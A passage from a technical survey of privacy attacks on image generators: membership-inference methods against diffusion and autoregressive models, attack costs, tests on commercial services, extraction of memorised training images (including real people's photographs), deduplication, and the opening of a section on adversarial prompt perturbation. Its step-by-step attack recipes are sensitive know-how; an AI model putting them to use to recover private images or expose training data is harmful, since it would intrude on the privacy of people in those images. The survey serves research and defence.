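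Even so, the surrogate attack found 40% of the members using only the pictures from Hayes and colleagues' face generator, so those pictures did contain evidence of membership. The averaging is therefore the best explanation for why the distance attack failed on faces. Running the nearest-picture attack on the same generator would show how much of that evidence a simple distance can recover.

### What a publisher of synthetic images can measure

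In the table, the attack works best on small training sets, the size a hospital would have with a few hundred scans of a rare disease. Chen and colleagues warn that with fewer than about 10,000 training images, releasing even the generated samples is highly likely to reveal which images were in the training set. That seems too strong for an attacker who has only the pictures, since their AUCs at 4,096 faces are 0.58 and 0.62. The warning does fit their results for training sets of about 1,000 faces or fewer.

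*Mace* (Xu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) describes a way for publishers to estimate the risk before a release. The publisher measures the distance from each training image and each held-out image to its nearest synthetic image. The method then estimates how accurately the best possible attacker could tell the two groups apart from that distance. In a test on a GAN trained on about 1,000 photographs of skin lesions, the synthetic images leaked much less about membership than the discriminator did. Xu and colleagues also suggest using the method to decide how many images to release.

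The estimate covers every attacker who uses the nearest distance, but an attacker can compute other scores from the same pictures, as the surrogate attack does. A low estimate is a reason to release the pictures rather than the model, but it doesn't prove that the pictures are safe.

### The cost of enough pictures

Chen and colleagues normally used 20,000 generated pictures and tried up to 100,000. Against a PGGAN trained on 20,000 faces, their calibrated attack had an AUC of 0.51 with 64 generated pictures, 0.54 with 20,000 and 0.55 with 100,000. Hilprecht and colleagues used a million per attack, and using ten million made no clear difference for single digits. The surrogate attack took about 1.6 million queries and 42 minutes of training. Hayes and colleagues estimated the cost at $2,352, based on what Google charged for classifying images.

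These numbers are manageable for a small GAN. A diffusion model that takes 50 steps per picture would need 5 million network evaluations to generate 100,000 pictures. At an illustrative price of two cents per picture, a hosted service would charge $2,000, which a company preparing a lawsuit could afford.

The main obstacle is that 100,000 pictures are far too few for a large training set. The easiest possible target would be a generator that only copies its training images, each with equal probability. With 512 training images, a batch of 20,000 pictures would contain each one about 39 times on average. With 20,000 training images, the same batch would miss about 37% of them. With a billion, 100,000 pictures would have a 0.01% chance of including the candidate image. For an even chance, the attacker would need about 693 million pictures, which would cost nearly $14 million at two cents each.

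Real diffusion models mostly produce new pictures, so random samples are even less likely to reveal whether a typical candidate was in the training set. Random sampling might work on a model that somebody has fine-tuned on a few hundred drawings, but the high AUCs reported for small training sets come from GANs trained from scratch. Against a large pre-trained model, the attacker has to steer generation towards the candidate with a prompt, an uploaded picture or chosen noise.

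## Testing a candidate image with prompts, image inputs and chosen noise

An attacker who can choose a generator's input can test for a candidate image directly instead of waiting for it to turn up by chance. Suppose a model trained on a billion images copies one of them in a tenth of the pictures it makes from that image's caption. An attacker who generates seven pictures from the caption has a slightly better than even chance of seeing the copy, while random sampling needs 693 million pictures or more for similar odds.

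The more closely an input describes the candidate image, the more the output will resemble it, whether or not the model trained on that image. For example, any good model will draw a red bicycle against a blue wall if the prompt describes one. The attacker therefore has to work out how much of the resemblance comes from training and how much from the input.

### Generating from the candidate's caption

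Pang and Wang, in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models*, prompt the target with the candidate's caption and measure how close the results come to the candidate. The service only has to accept a prompt and return finished pictures. The attack has six steps:

1. If the candidate has no caption, write one with BLIP-2, an image-captioning model.
2. Send the caption to the target m times. The default is three.
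3. Run the candidate and the generated pictures through an image encoder, which divides each picture into patches (196 in a typical encoder) and returns an embedding for every patch.
4. Compare each patch of a generated picture with the same patch of the candidate, using cosine similarity. This equals 1 when two embeddings point in exactly the same direction.
5. Average each patch's scores over the m pictures.
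6. Give the 196 averages to a classifier, which answers "member" or "non-member".

The attacker trains the classifier using a shadow model. They fine-tune a public model on some of their auxiliary images, hold back an equal number, and run steps 1 to 5 on both groups. The results for the held-back images show how much likeness to expect from the caption alone.

As a simplified example, suppose each picture gets one score, and the three pictures score 0.82, 0.71 and 0.81, an average of 0.78. On the shadow model, members average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and non-members average 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.08. If both groups follow normal distributions, a score of 0.78 is about nine times as likely for a member as for a non-member. But if only 1 in 100 candidates is a member, this candidate still has only about a 9% chance of being one.

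Pang and Wang tested the attack on Stable Diffusion v1-5, which they fine-tuned by default on 100 images for 500 epochs. Their best AUCs were 0.95 on celebrity faces, 0.85 on pictures from Wikipedia and 0.93 on MS COCO photographs. Each is the best of 20 combinations of image encoder and attacker knowledge, so these scores slightly overstate the attack's performance. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 64%, 15% and 61% of members in the same three tests. These percentages are rough if each test used 100 non-members to match the 100 members, because that rate would then allow only one false positive.

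The results depend heavily on the set-up, in which the model saw every training image 500 times. When Pang and Wang kept the 500 epochs but fine-tuned on 1,000 faces, the accuracy of the classifier version fell from about 87% to somewhere above 60%. The attack therefore suits a model fine-tuned heavily on a small portfolio.

The attack also depends on how well its captions match the training captions. In the tests above, the attacker who had no captions first trained the captioning model on auxiliary data so that it wrote in their style. With an off-the-shelf captioning model, the AUC on faces dropped from 0.93 to about 0.60. A mismatched shadow model did much less harm. When Pang and Wang used Kandinsky, a generator with a different design, as the shadow model, the AUC on faces was still at least 0.85.

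They also offer a theoretical argument, that membership becomes more likely as

‖ x₀ − x̂_θ(xₜ, t) ‖²

gets smaller. Here x₀ is the candidate, xₜ is a noised version of it and x̂_θ is the clean image that the model recovers from xₜ. This is the training loss in another form. But the attack never gives the model a noised candidate, since it starts every picture from fresh noise and supplies only a caption. The argument therefore supports loss attacks better than it supports this one, which rests mainly on its experimental results.

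An artist might want to use the attack on models that imitate their style. Pang and Wang tried this with seven fine-tuned models from Civitai, a website where people share them. For the Van Gogh model, the average similarity between its imitations and his paintings was 0.92, compared with 0.44 for unrelated material. The AUCs for the seven models ranged from 0.86 to 0.91. However, the test compared pictures in an artist's style with unrelated pictures, so a high score could show that the model had learned from Van Gogh without showing that a particular painting was in the fine-tuning set.

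In a test on 100 MS COCO images, the attacker had captions and some known members. Fine-tuning with DP-SGD, at a privacy budget of ε = 10, cut the share of members identified from 58% to 2% at a false-positive rate of 1%. But the protected model's pictures looked much like those of the original Stable Diffusion, so the defence had apparently removed most of what the fine-tuning was meant to add.

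### Sending the candidate to a variation service

Prompting with a caption is a poor way to test for an image that the model saw only a few times during pre-training, because a pre-trained model often makes very different pictures from the same prompt. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Towards Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for Diffusion Models* and upload the candidate image instead. Their attack, ReDiffuse, needs a service that adds noise to an uploaded image and then removes it.

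The attacker uploads the candidate ten times, with the same noise level but fresh noise each time. They average the ten returned pictures pixel by pixel and measure the distance between the average and the candidate. A small distance suggests that the candidate was in the training set.

Li and colleagues average the pictures before comparing them, whereas Pang and Wang compare first and average the scores. The order matters because averaging pictures cancels random errors but leaves systematic ones. If each colour value has a systematic error b and a random error with standard deviation s, the typical error after n uploads is

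√( b² + s²/n )

Suppose the random error is 0.10 for every image, but the systematic error is 0.02 for members and 0.05 for non-members.

| | Typical error, 1 upload | Typical error, 10 uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Member | 0.102 | 0.037 |
| Non-member | 0.112 | 0.059 |

After one upload the non-member's error is about 10% larger than the member's, and after ten it is almost 60% larger.

It is less clear why members should have a smaller systematic error. Li and colleagues argue that if the model's noise predictions for a training image were off in a consistent direction, further training would have corrected them. But training reduces the average loss over all the images, and correcting the error on one can increase it on others. Li and colleagues accept that zero systematic error is a strong assumption, and expect only a smaller error for members in practice.

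On a small diffusion model trained on half of CIFAR-10, ReDiffuse had an AUC of 0.96, slightly above the attacks that read the network's noise predictions. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 40.7% of members, while a variant of PIA caught 50.4%. For this test, Li and colleagues measured distance with a neural network trained on a fifth of the images and their true membership labels, which an outsider wouldn't have. They used an ordinary distance to test a diffusion transformer, which replaces the usual denoising network with a transformer. On this model, trained on 100,000 ImageNet pictures, ReDiffuse had an AUC of 0.97 and caught 47.3% of members at the same false-positive rate.

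The result for Stable Diffusion v1-4 is harder to trust. ReDiffuse had an AUC of 0.81, but the members came from LAION-5B, a collection of captioned web images, and the non-members from MS COCO, so the attack could have been distinguishing the two collections rather than detecting membership. It also added only 10 of the 1,000 steps of noise, so the output may have depended mostly on how well the autoencoder compressed and rebuilt each picture. Averaging several uploads didn't help, which fits this explanation, though Li and colleagues attribute it to the larger pictures being more stable. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* reports AUCs of about 0.5 for ReDiffuse on early versions of Stable Diffusion, using a benchmark with matched members and non-members.

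ReDiffuse also becomes less accurate when the service adds too much noise, because little of the candidate image is left to recover. People use variation services to get noticeably different pictures, so the default noise level may well be too high for the attack. Some services let users choose the level, which would give an attacker a better chance.

### Choosing the initial noise

Lian and colleagues put the information about the candidate image into the starting noise. They rely on a flaw in the training of diffusion models. The last noising step should leave nothing of the training image, but in Stable Diffusion √ᾱ_T is 0.068, so even the noisiest training input contains the original image at about 7% of its strength. The network can learn to use this trace, and Lian and colleagues argue that it learns to do so especially well for the images it trains on.

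To exploit this, the attacker needs noise that contains a trace of the candidate. They get it through DDIM inversion, which roughly reverses a sampler that adds no fresh noise between steps. Starting from the candidate, each step of the inversion computes

x̂₀ = ( xₜ₋₁ − √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · ε̂ ) / √ᾱₜ₋₁

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂

where ε̂ is the network's noise prediction for xₜ₋₁. The first line estimates the clean image, and the second mixes it with slightly more of the predicted noise. Ordinary noising would use random noise, which has no connection with the picture.

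Inversion requires the network's predictions, which the target doesn't provide. The attacker therefore runs it on the public model that the developer fine-tuned:

1. Run 100 steps of inversion on the public base model, using the candidate and its caption.
2. Send the resulting noise and the caption to the target.
3. Measure the pixel distance between the one picture that comes back and the candidate.
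4. Call the candidate a member if the distance is below a threshold.

This works only if the base model and the fine-tuned model respond to the noise similarly. Lian and colleagues tested this by comparing cross-attention maps, which show where in the picture the network applies each word of the prompt. One set of maps came from noise inverted on the base model, and the other from noise inverted on the fine-tuned model. The cosine similarity between them was about 0.97 after 50 epochs of fine-tuning and about 0.9 after 300.

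The next table gives the AUCs for Stable Diffusion v1-4 fine-tuned on four sets of captioned images. The last column gives the results of the chosen-noise attack with captions written by BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2.

| Fine-tuning set | Images | Chosen noise | Random noise | Pang and Wang's classifier | Chosen noise, BLIP captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon | 416 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.61 | Not reported |
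| text-to-image-2M | 500 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| MS COCO | 2,500 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Flickr | 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The fourth column uses the same captions and distance measure as the third, so the difference between them comes from the noise. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack identified 14% to 22% of members.

Without the original captions, it caught 5–7%, and most of its advantage over guessing disappeared on Flickr. A caption may matter more here than for Pang and Wang, because the attacker uses it for both inversion and generation. An illustrator who doesn't know how a studio captioned the drawings should expect results closer to the last column.

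Inversion with the wrong base model works better if that model is closely related to the right one. In one test, Stable Diffusion v1-5 and 2-1 gave AUCs of 0.89 and 0.88, while SDXL-Turbo, whose architecture is substantially different, gave 0.77.

The attack also worked against a defence that stopped others. Lian and colleagues fine-tuned a model on MS COCO with a method that checks for memorisation during training and adjusts the process when it finds any. This cut SecMI's AUC from 0.89 to 0.51, but their attack's AUC fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. A developer who tested this defence only against SecMI would wrongly conclude that the model no longer leaked.

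The attacker could correct for plain images with fairly little compute by using the base model as the reference model. They would use it to generate a second picture from the same noise, then subtract that picture's distance to the candidate image from the first picture's distance.

### Rewording the caption

SD-MIA, the attack in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, requires the attacker to control only the text prompt. It tests whether the generator keeps producing images close to the candidate when the attacker changes the caption.

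The paper's case for changing the text starts from what happens to a small change in an uploaded image. The encoder of a latent diffusion model smooths away fine detail. If J is the matrix that describes how the compressed version responds to small changes in the image, then

‖δz‖ ≲ ‖J‖ · ‖δx‖

where δx is the change to the image and δz is what remains of it after compression. The paper takes ‖J‖ to be much smaller than 1. The sampler then adds noise, which drowns most of the remainder. Members and non-members therefore respond almost identically.

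Text follows a different route, because the network receives the encoded caption at every denoising step without any added noise. A changed caption can thus influence the whole process. If p is the probability of generating the candidate and c is the encoded caption, a small change δc alters that probability by about

|δp| ≈ | ∇p · δc |

where ∇p is the gradient of p with respect to c. For a member, the paper expects the gradient to be close to zero, because training has tied a whole neighbourhood of similar captions to the same picture. For a non-member, rewording should move the output further from the candidate.

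There is some direct evidence for this. The researchers found that small changes to the caption vectors inside a model barely affected how often it could reproduce members but sharply reduced how often it could reproduce non-members. SD-MIA's rewordings changed the vectors by much less than members could withstand.

However, the gradient is also close to zero when the model almost never generates the candidate, because small changes in wording then make little difference. Suppose rewording the prompt lowers a member's similarity score from 0.85 to 0.82 and a typical non-member's from 0.70 to 0.60. The score of a non-member that the model can't generate at all might fall from 0.45 to 0.44. An attacker who looked only at the drop would judge this last image the most likely member. Famous subjects could also cause errors, because many captions for the Mona Lisa lead to the same picture, whichever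 photograph of it was in the training data.

In practice, SD-MIA works like this:

1. Ask a language model (GPT-5 in the experiments) for three kinds of rewording. One changes only the phrasing, one changes the artistic style, and one changes the subject but keeps the style.
2. Discard rewordings whose embeddings have moved too far from the original's. The minimum similarity is 0.9 for phrasing, 0.8 for style and 0.6 for subject.
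3. Generate ten pictures from each remaining caption.
4. Score each picture against the candidate, and average the highest-scoring share for each kind of rewording.
5. Combine the three averages and subtract the score for the original caption.

The paper uses larger changes, such as a change of subject, to find where the neighbourhood of similar captions ends, even though a model that has memorised a photograph of a cat should still produce a dog when prompted for one. It reports that all three kinds of rewording help.

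The attacker doesn't need the original caption. The attack was only slightly weaker with a caption written by BLIP-2, perhaps because it already involves trying many wordings. It would be less effective against a service that rewrites prompts before passing them to the generator, since rewriting might turn two deliberately different captions into nearly the same text.

SD-MIA can also attack models other than diffusion models, because it uses only finished pictures. Against Infinity, an autoregressive image model, its AUC was 0.59, compared with 0.56 for Pang and Wang's method. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it correctly identified about 6% of the training images. This performance is better than chance but far too weak to show that a particular picture was in the training data.

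### What it costs to test a portfolio

An illustrator testing 200 drawings would pay very different amounts depending on the attack. The table assumes a price of two cents per finished picture. For SD-MIA, it also assumes ten pictures for each of 16 captions: the original and five rewordings of each kind.

| Attack | Pictures per drawing | Pictures for 200 drawings | Price | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
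| Pang and Wang | 3 | 600 | $12 | Fine-tune a shadow model, and a captioning model if captions are missing |
| ReDiffuse | 10 | 2,000 | $40 | Set a threshold |
| Lian and colleagues | 1 | 200 | $4 | Run the inversion on the base model and set a threshold |
| SD-MIA | 160 | 32,000 | $640 | Write the rewordings, caption every picture and set a threshold |

Pang and Wang's attack needs more resources for fine-tuning than for the pictures. Each fine-tuning run took them three days on average on two A100 data-centre graphics processors. The other three attacks need calibration images to set their thresholds.

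Someone preparing a legal complaint could manage any of these budgets, but the attack with the smallest budget requires a service that lets users supply the noise, and far fewer services accept noise than text. SD-MIA needs the most pictures but uses the most widely available interface.

### Tests on commercial models

Tests on commercial models are the most realistic, but they are also the ones where researchers know least about which images were in the training data. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* tested SD-MIA on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o and on Google's Gemini 2.0. The images treated as members of the training data came from LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned web images. The non-members were photographs released on Flickr after 1 January 2025, chosen to be too recent for the models' training data. On all three models,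 SD-MIA did better than the earlier black-box attack it was compared with.

LAION-2B is a sound source of members for early versions of Stable Diffusion, whose developers trained on it. But the developers of DALL-E 3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 haven't confirmed that they trained these models on the LAION-2B images in this test. They may well have collected many of the same images from the web, but outsiders can't tell which.

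Wrong membership labels could hide a successful attack. Suppose the attack's true AUC is 0.80, but only half of the supposed members were in the training data and the other half score like non-members. The measured AUC would be 0.65, because half of the comparisons would be between two non-members, where the attack does no better than chance.

The opposite error is more worrying for anyone who wants to use the results as evidence. If the two collections differ in a way that affects the score, the AUC could be well above 0.5 even if none of the images was in the training data. The researchers tried to rule this out by matching the collections, and a simple classifier given only the images' embeddings could tell them apart just 51.8% of the time. This check is useful, but SD-MIA measures how well a generator can recreate a picture from its caption, which could still differ between the collections.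 Photographs from 2025 may show products or events that an older model can't generate. Older web pictures may have many near-duplicates online, which would make their subjects easier to generate even if the exact file was not in the training data.

Li and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they ran ReDiffuse on DALL-E 2, which offered an image-variation service. They used 30 famous paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Leonardo da Vinci, Dalí and Rembrandt as members, assuming that OpenAI had trained on them. The non-members were pictures that Stable Diffusion 3 generated from the same titles. The AUC was 0.76 or 0.88, depending on the distance measure. The non-members were certainly not in DALL-E 2's training data, but they were AI-generated, while the members were widely reproduced paintings. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the paintings may not be members and that the two groups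 may differ in other ways. The test shows that ReDiffuse can run on a commercial service, but gives little indication of how often it would be right about an obscure illustrator's drawing.

Researchers can no longer repeat either DALL-E test through OpenAI's API. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI removed DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 from the API on 12 May 2026, the shutdown date given in OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder*.

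## Recovering training images from a generator

An attacker looking for private photographs in a model has no candidate image to test, so they must get the generator to produce a copy and then recognise it among many new pictures. Carlini et al. (2023) did this with Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, which also contains the likelihood-ratio membership attack on CIFAR-10 models.

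### What counts as a copy

A generated image almost never matches a training image in every pixel, so the definition has to allow some difference. Nasr and colleagues call a training image x extractable if some efficient procedure, which does not receive x as input, outputs an image x̂ with

ℓ(x, x̂) ≤ δ

where ℓ is a distance and δ a threshold. For Stable Diffusion they set δ at 0.15 and used

ℓ₂(a, b) = √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

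where d is the number of colour values in the image. The result lies between 0 and 1. For scale, saving a picture as a JPEG at quality level 50 moves it by about 0.02.

This is a strict standard. Stable Diffusion can produce a recognisable photograph of Barack Obama, but in the paper's example every training image is more than 0.3 away from the generated one, so it doesn't count as a copy.

Pixel distance alone also gives false matches, mostly between images with large plain areas. On CIFAR-10, even a threshold of 0.05 returned almost only blue skies and green landscapes. One generated image of a blue sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image, but it was about as close to many other skies. A genuine copy was 0.07 from its original, while almost every other training image was more than 0.2 away. No single threshold can include the copy and exclude the sky, because the copy has the larger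 distance.

Nasr and colleagues therefore divided by the distance to the neighbours:

ℓ(x̂, x) = ℓ₂(x̂, x) / ( α · average of ℓ₂(x̂, y) )

The average covers the 50 training images y closest to the generated picture, and α is 0.5. If those images are on average 0.065 away from the sky and 0.20 away from the copy, the sky scores 1.85 and the copy 0.70, so the copy correctly gets the lower score. Only someone with the whole training set can make this correction.

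### The attack on Stable Diffusion

Version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion has 890 million weights and trained on 160 million captioned images. Nasr and colleagues expected it to have memorised images that appeared many times, so they looked for those first. Comparing 160 million images pixel by pixel would take far too long. They compared CLIP embeddings instead, and took the captions of the 350,000 images with the most near-duplicates. The attack then has four steps:

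1. Send each caption to the model 500 times, with a new random seed each time.
2. Cut every picture into 16 tiles. The distance between two pictures is the largest distance between any pair of matching tiles.
3. Link any two pictures from the same caption whose distance is small.
4. Flag the caption if at least ten of its pictures all link to one another.

An attacker can use agreement between pictures instead of a confidence score. Different seeds normally give different pictures, so ten near-identical ones suggest that the model is reproducing something it has stored. This works without access to the loss and without knowing or controlling the seeds.

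Comparing images tile by tile helps avoid counting different images as copies because they share a plain background. Suppose two product photographs share a grey background and differ in only one of 16 tiles, by 0.4. The distance over the whole image is √(0.4²/16) = 0.1, which would pass for a copy, but the largest tile distance is still 0.4.

The rule of ten reduces false alarms but misses rarer copies. If a model reproduces a training image in 4% of the pictures it generates for that image's caption, 500 pictures will almost certainly include at least ten copies. If it does so in 1% of them, the chance of getting at least ten is about 3%.

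The run produced 175 million pictures. Nasr and colleagues ranked the flagged ones by how closely the pictures in each group agreed, and compared them with the training images. They found 94 within the 0.15 threshold and identified another 13 near-copies by eye among the top 1,000. The paper gives the total as 109, although 94 and 13 make 107. The ranking identified 50 memorised images before the first false alarm. Of the recovered images, 58% were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject, 17% were products for sale, and 14% were logos and posters.

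### What the attacker needs and what the researchers needed

To repeat the attack on one caption, an outsider needs the caption and 500 generated images, which would cost $10 at two cents each. At that price, the full run would cost $3.5 million, or about $32,000 per recovered image. An attacker interested in one person would try only a handful of captions, and these may not have to be exact. The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" recovered a training photograph captioned "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz", with a distance of 0.031 between the generated image and the original.

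The researchers also needed the training set, both to choose which captions to try and to check the results. Without it, an attacker can see that ten generated pictures are nearly identical but cannot tell whether they match a training image. A prompt for a plain white square would also give ten near-identical pictures. If the original is online, a reverse image search may find it. The search would not find a private scan, so the attacker might hold a real patient's image without being able to prove it.

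Nasr and colleagues are open about this. They say that they assume known captions in order to study the worst case.

### Imagen

Google has not published Imagen's training set, so only people with inside access could run this test. Several of the researchers worked at Google. The team generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 1,000 most duplicated images and recovered 23 training images.

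Nasr and colleagues conclude that Imagen memorises at a significantly higher rate than Stable Diffusion. The raw rates, 2.3% against 0.03%, exaggerate the gap because the Stable Diffusion run went much further down the list of duplicated images. Better evidence comes from a second test, in which the researchers tried to recover unusual images, meaning those whose CLIP embeddings lay far from those of their 1,000 nearest neighbours. They recovered three of the 500 most unusual images in Imagen's training set, and all three appeared there only once. They tried the 10,000 most unusual images in Stable Diffusion's training set and recovered none. They attribute the difference to Imagen having more than twice as many weights and training for longer on fewer images.

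### Completing images with autoregressive models

Autoregressive models give an attacker another way in, because they can continue an image from its opening tokens. The 698 images that Kowalczuk and colleagues recovered came from VAR-d30, a model with 2.1 billion weights trained on ImageNet. Their method works as follows:

1. Feed each tokenised training image to the model and have it predict all the tokens in a single pass.
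2. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, keep the five images with the fewest wrong predictions.
3. Give the model the first tokens of each of these 5,000 images and let it generate the rest, always taking the most probable token.
4. Decode the result and compare it with the original, using a neural network built to detect copies. A similarity of at least 0.75 counts as memorised.

The same procedure recovered 36 images from RAR-XXL, which trains on tokens in shuffled order, and five from MAR-H. Many of the recovered images have unusual backgrounds. Kowalczuk and colleagues suspect that an odd background in the opening tokens points the model to a particular training image.

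The procedure receives the whole training image in step 1 and part of it in step 3, so it isn't extraction as defined above. It is closer to what Nasr and colleagues call data reconstruction, in which the attacker already has part of the image. They tested a version of this on diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10. They hid the left half of an image, had the model fill it in 5,000 times, and kept the ten versions with the lowest loss relative to their loss under a model not trained on the image. These were much closer to the original when the image was in the training set.

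Kowalczuk and colleagues recovered 698 training images from 5,000 generations, and they contrast this with the 50 recovered from 175 million generations for Stable Diffusion. This comparison makes their attack look stronger than it is. The 50 are only the images found before any false alarm, and the Stable Diffusion attack started from captions, so its attacker knew far less than one who starts from the training images, as theirs does. The result is still worrying for a developer, who has the training set and can now see that the model completes hundreds of training images almost exactly.

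### Attacks that need less from the training data

Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, greatly reduced the computation needed for extraction. When Stable Diffusion has memorised an image, its caption often produces a sharp picture after a single denoising step, while other captions produce a blur. An attacker can test a caption with one network evaluation before generating a full image. Webster still took the captions from the training data and used the model's internals to shortlist 30,000 of them.

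He also described "template verbatims", in which the model reproduces most of a training image but changes one region, such as the print on a phone case. A whole-image distance misses these copies, so checking for one means finding the original and masking the region that varies.

Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, tried to recover these templates without using training captions or inspecting weights. Online print-on-demand shops paste thousands of designs onto the same product photograph. The researchers collected 108 product names from such shops, added words like "Floral" or "blue", and generated 11,400 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They masked the printed region where they could, looked for pictures that matched outside it, and traced the originals with Google Lens and by browsing the shops. They identified 67 templates,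 and 43 of the 108 product names produced at least one. Some templates contained real people, and the prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt", for example, produced a real person's face.

The researchers did much of the matching by eye, so they may have seen matches they hoped to find. As a check, they showed 70 volunteers source images beside generated ones, and the volunteers' answers broadly supported the matches. They also tried 35 short prompts written by ordinary users, and 15 of them produced a known template. They chose these prompts because they contained the product names, so the result can't be used to estimate how often users in general would get a known template.

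There is less evidence that training images can be recovered from newer models. Yarkoni and colleagues reused prompts that had worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found copied templates in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX Schnell and Midjourney v6.1, but the copies were fewer than in the older model and often altered. They show examples but give no totals. A search designed for the newer models might find more.

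Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, search for training images without using prompts. Starting from any image, they add noise and then denoise the result, repeating this cycle up to 10,000 times. If the image stops changing for hundreds of cycles, they treat it as a possible training image. In one run on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the image settled into a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 cycles, then abruptly changed to a room with a white couch. A reverse image search found both rooms on shopping sites that paste different artworks onto the same wall.

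If each cycle adds too little noise, the picture settles into a flat colour or a pattern of stripes, so stability alone doesn't prove memorisation. The run with the two rooms noised the picture through 86% of the sampler's 50 steps, so its 10,000 cycles took about 430,000 network evaluations, enough to generate 8,600 pictures normally. The attacker has to control the noising and denoising, which makes this a gray-box attack. Sharma and Martiniani acknowledge that the attack doesn't work through an ordinary text-to-image API.

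Fine-tuned models may be easier targets. In *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024), the attacker downloads both the fine-tuned model and the pre-trained model it was built from, and tries to recover as much of the fine-tuning set as possible. By default, the attacker also knows the training captions, which some people publish with their models.

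| Attack | Model weights | Taken from the training data | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Not needed | Captions | 109 images |
| Nasr and colleagues, Imagen | Not needed | Captions | 23 images |
| Kowalczuk and colleagues, three autoregressive models | Needed | The images themselves | 698, 36 and 5 images |
| Webster, Stable Diffusion | Used to shortlist captions | Captions | 153 images, as Yarkoni and colleagues count them |
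| Yarkoni and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Not needed | Nothing directly | 67 templates |
| Sharma and Martiniani, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Not inspected, but the attacker controls the sampler | Nothing | No total given |

The last column does not reliably show which model leaks most. Thousands of training images can share one template, and each study searched in a different place and used its own test for what counts as a copy.

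### Why duplicates raise the risk

Training minimises an average over the training set, so an image that appears 100 times counts 100 times. In the ideal denoiser that Do and Alabi analyse, each copy also adds its own weight to the prediction, so 100 copies have 100 times the weight of one.

Even so, 100 copies are fewer than one in a million of Stable Diffusion's training images. Such a small share can probably matter because of the caption. If all the copies have the same caption, few other images will influence the output for a prompt with that caption. Sharma and Martiniani cite a finding by Somepalli and others that fits this explanation: copying was common in models that take text and much rarer in those that don't.

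Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues recovered from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. They warn that this overstates the role of duplication, because they searched only among heavily duplicated images. The three unique images recovered from Imagen show that a model can memorise an image that appears only once in its training set. Some images also seem easy for any model to memorise. On CIFAR-10, they recovered 244 of the same images from both a GAN and the diffusion models, compared with about ten expected by chance.

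The obvious remedy is to delete duplicates before training. Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 and trained again. The number of different training images recovered from about a million generated pictures fell from 1,280 to 986 (23%). The two counts may not be directly comparable, because the 1,280 came from 16 models, each trained on half of the data, while the paper mentions only one retrained model. The researchers expected a larger effect on models like Stable Diffusion, where extraction was more closely tied to duplication, but they didn't retrain one to test this.

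Removing duplicates is less effective against templates, because two pictures of the same T-shirt model wearing different prints may not look similar enough for a filter to remove either. Webster found that systems whose developers had removed duplicates still produced template copies, and Yarkoni and colleagues found many variants of a single product image that duplicate detectors had not flagged. To catch these variants, a filter would have to locate the printed region and ignore it.

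### Why few extracted images don't mean hidden membership

An extraction attack that recovers almost nothing doesn't show that the training data is safe, because the count covers only the images the attack looked for. The run on Stable Diffusion used the captions of about 0.2% of the training images, and the rule of ten ignored copies that appeared only occasionally. Sharma and Martiniani argue that ordinary sampling may substantially understate memorisation, because it rarely reaches some of the images their cycles settle on. They haven't measured how many images ordinary sampling misses.

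Extraction also requires much stronger memorisation than membership inference does, because the model has to reproduce a training image almost whole, while membership inference needs only a slightly different score for training images than for other images. Nasr and colleagues extracted about 2.5% of CIFAR-10, while their likelihood-ratio attack identified 71% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, though part of that gap comes from the likelihood-ratio attack's better access.

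Differences in access can't explain the gap between extraction and membership inference in the autoregressive models, because Kowalczuk and colleagues had the weights for both attacks. They extracted no training images from VAR-d24 or RAR-XL, which are smaller relatives of the models that did leak images. Their membership attack still identified 25% and 26% of members, respectively, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

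Duplicating a training image makes a generator more likely to copy it but makes its membership in the training set harder to detect. The CIFAR-10 images that were hardest for the membership attack of Nasr and colleagues were all duplicates, because a model can train on an image's duplicate when the image itself is left out. The easiest were unique images that looked unlike the rest of the dataset. Removing duplicates should therefore make generated copies rarer, but it does little to protect unusual images, and it may make membership easier to detect for images that used to have duplicates.

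## Changing outputs through the prompt

An attacker can change the prompt slightly, perhaps with a typing error or an extra word, so that the picture leaves out the object the user asked for. This doesn't require the generator to have memorised anything. Most of these attacks date from 2023 and target Stable Diffusion or models of about the same age, so they are early results. Some need the model's weights, some need only its text encoder, and some work from finished pictures.

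### The objective

Let c be the original prompt, c′ the altered one, and s(x, c) a similarity score between a picture x and the original prompt. The attacker looks for the c′ that solves

minimise E[ s(x, c) ] over c′,  with x drawn from p(x | c′),  subject to d(c, c′) ≤ η

where p(x | c′) is the distribution of pictures the generator makes from c′, d measures how far the prompt has changed, and η is the largest change allowed. The attacker can't compute the expectation exactly. Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, replace an expectation of this kind with the average over n generated pictures.

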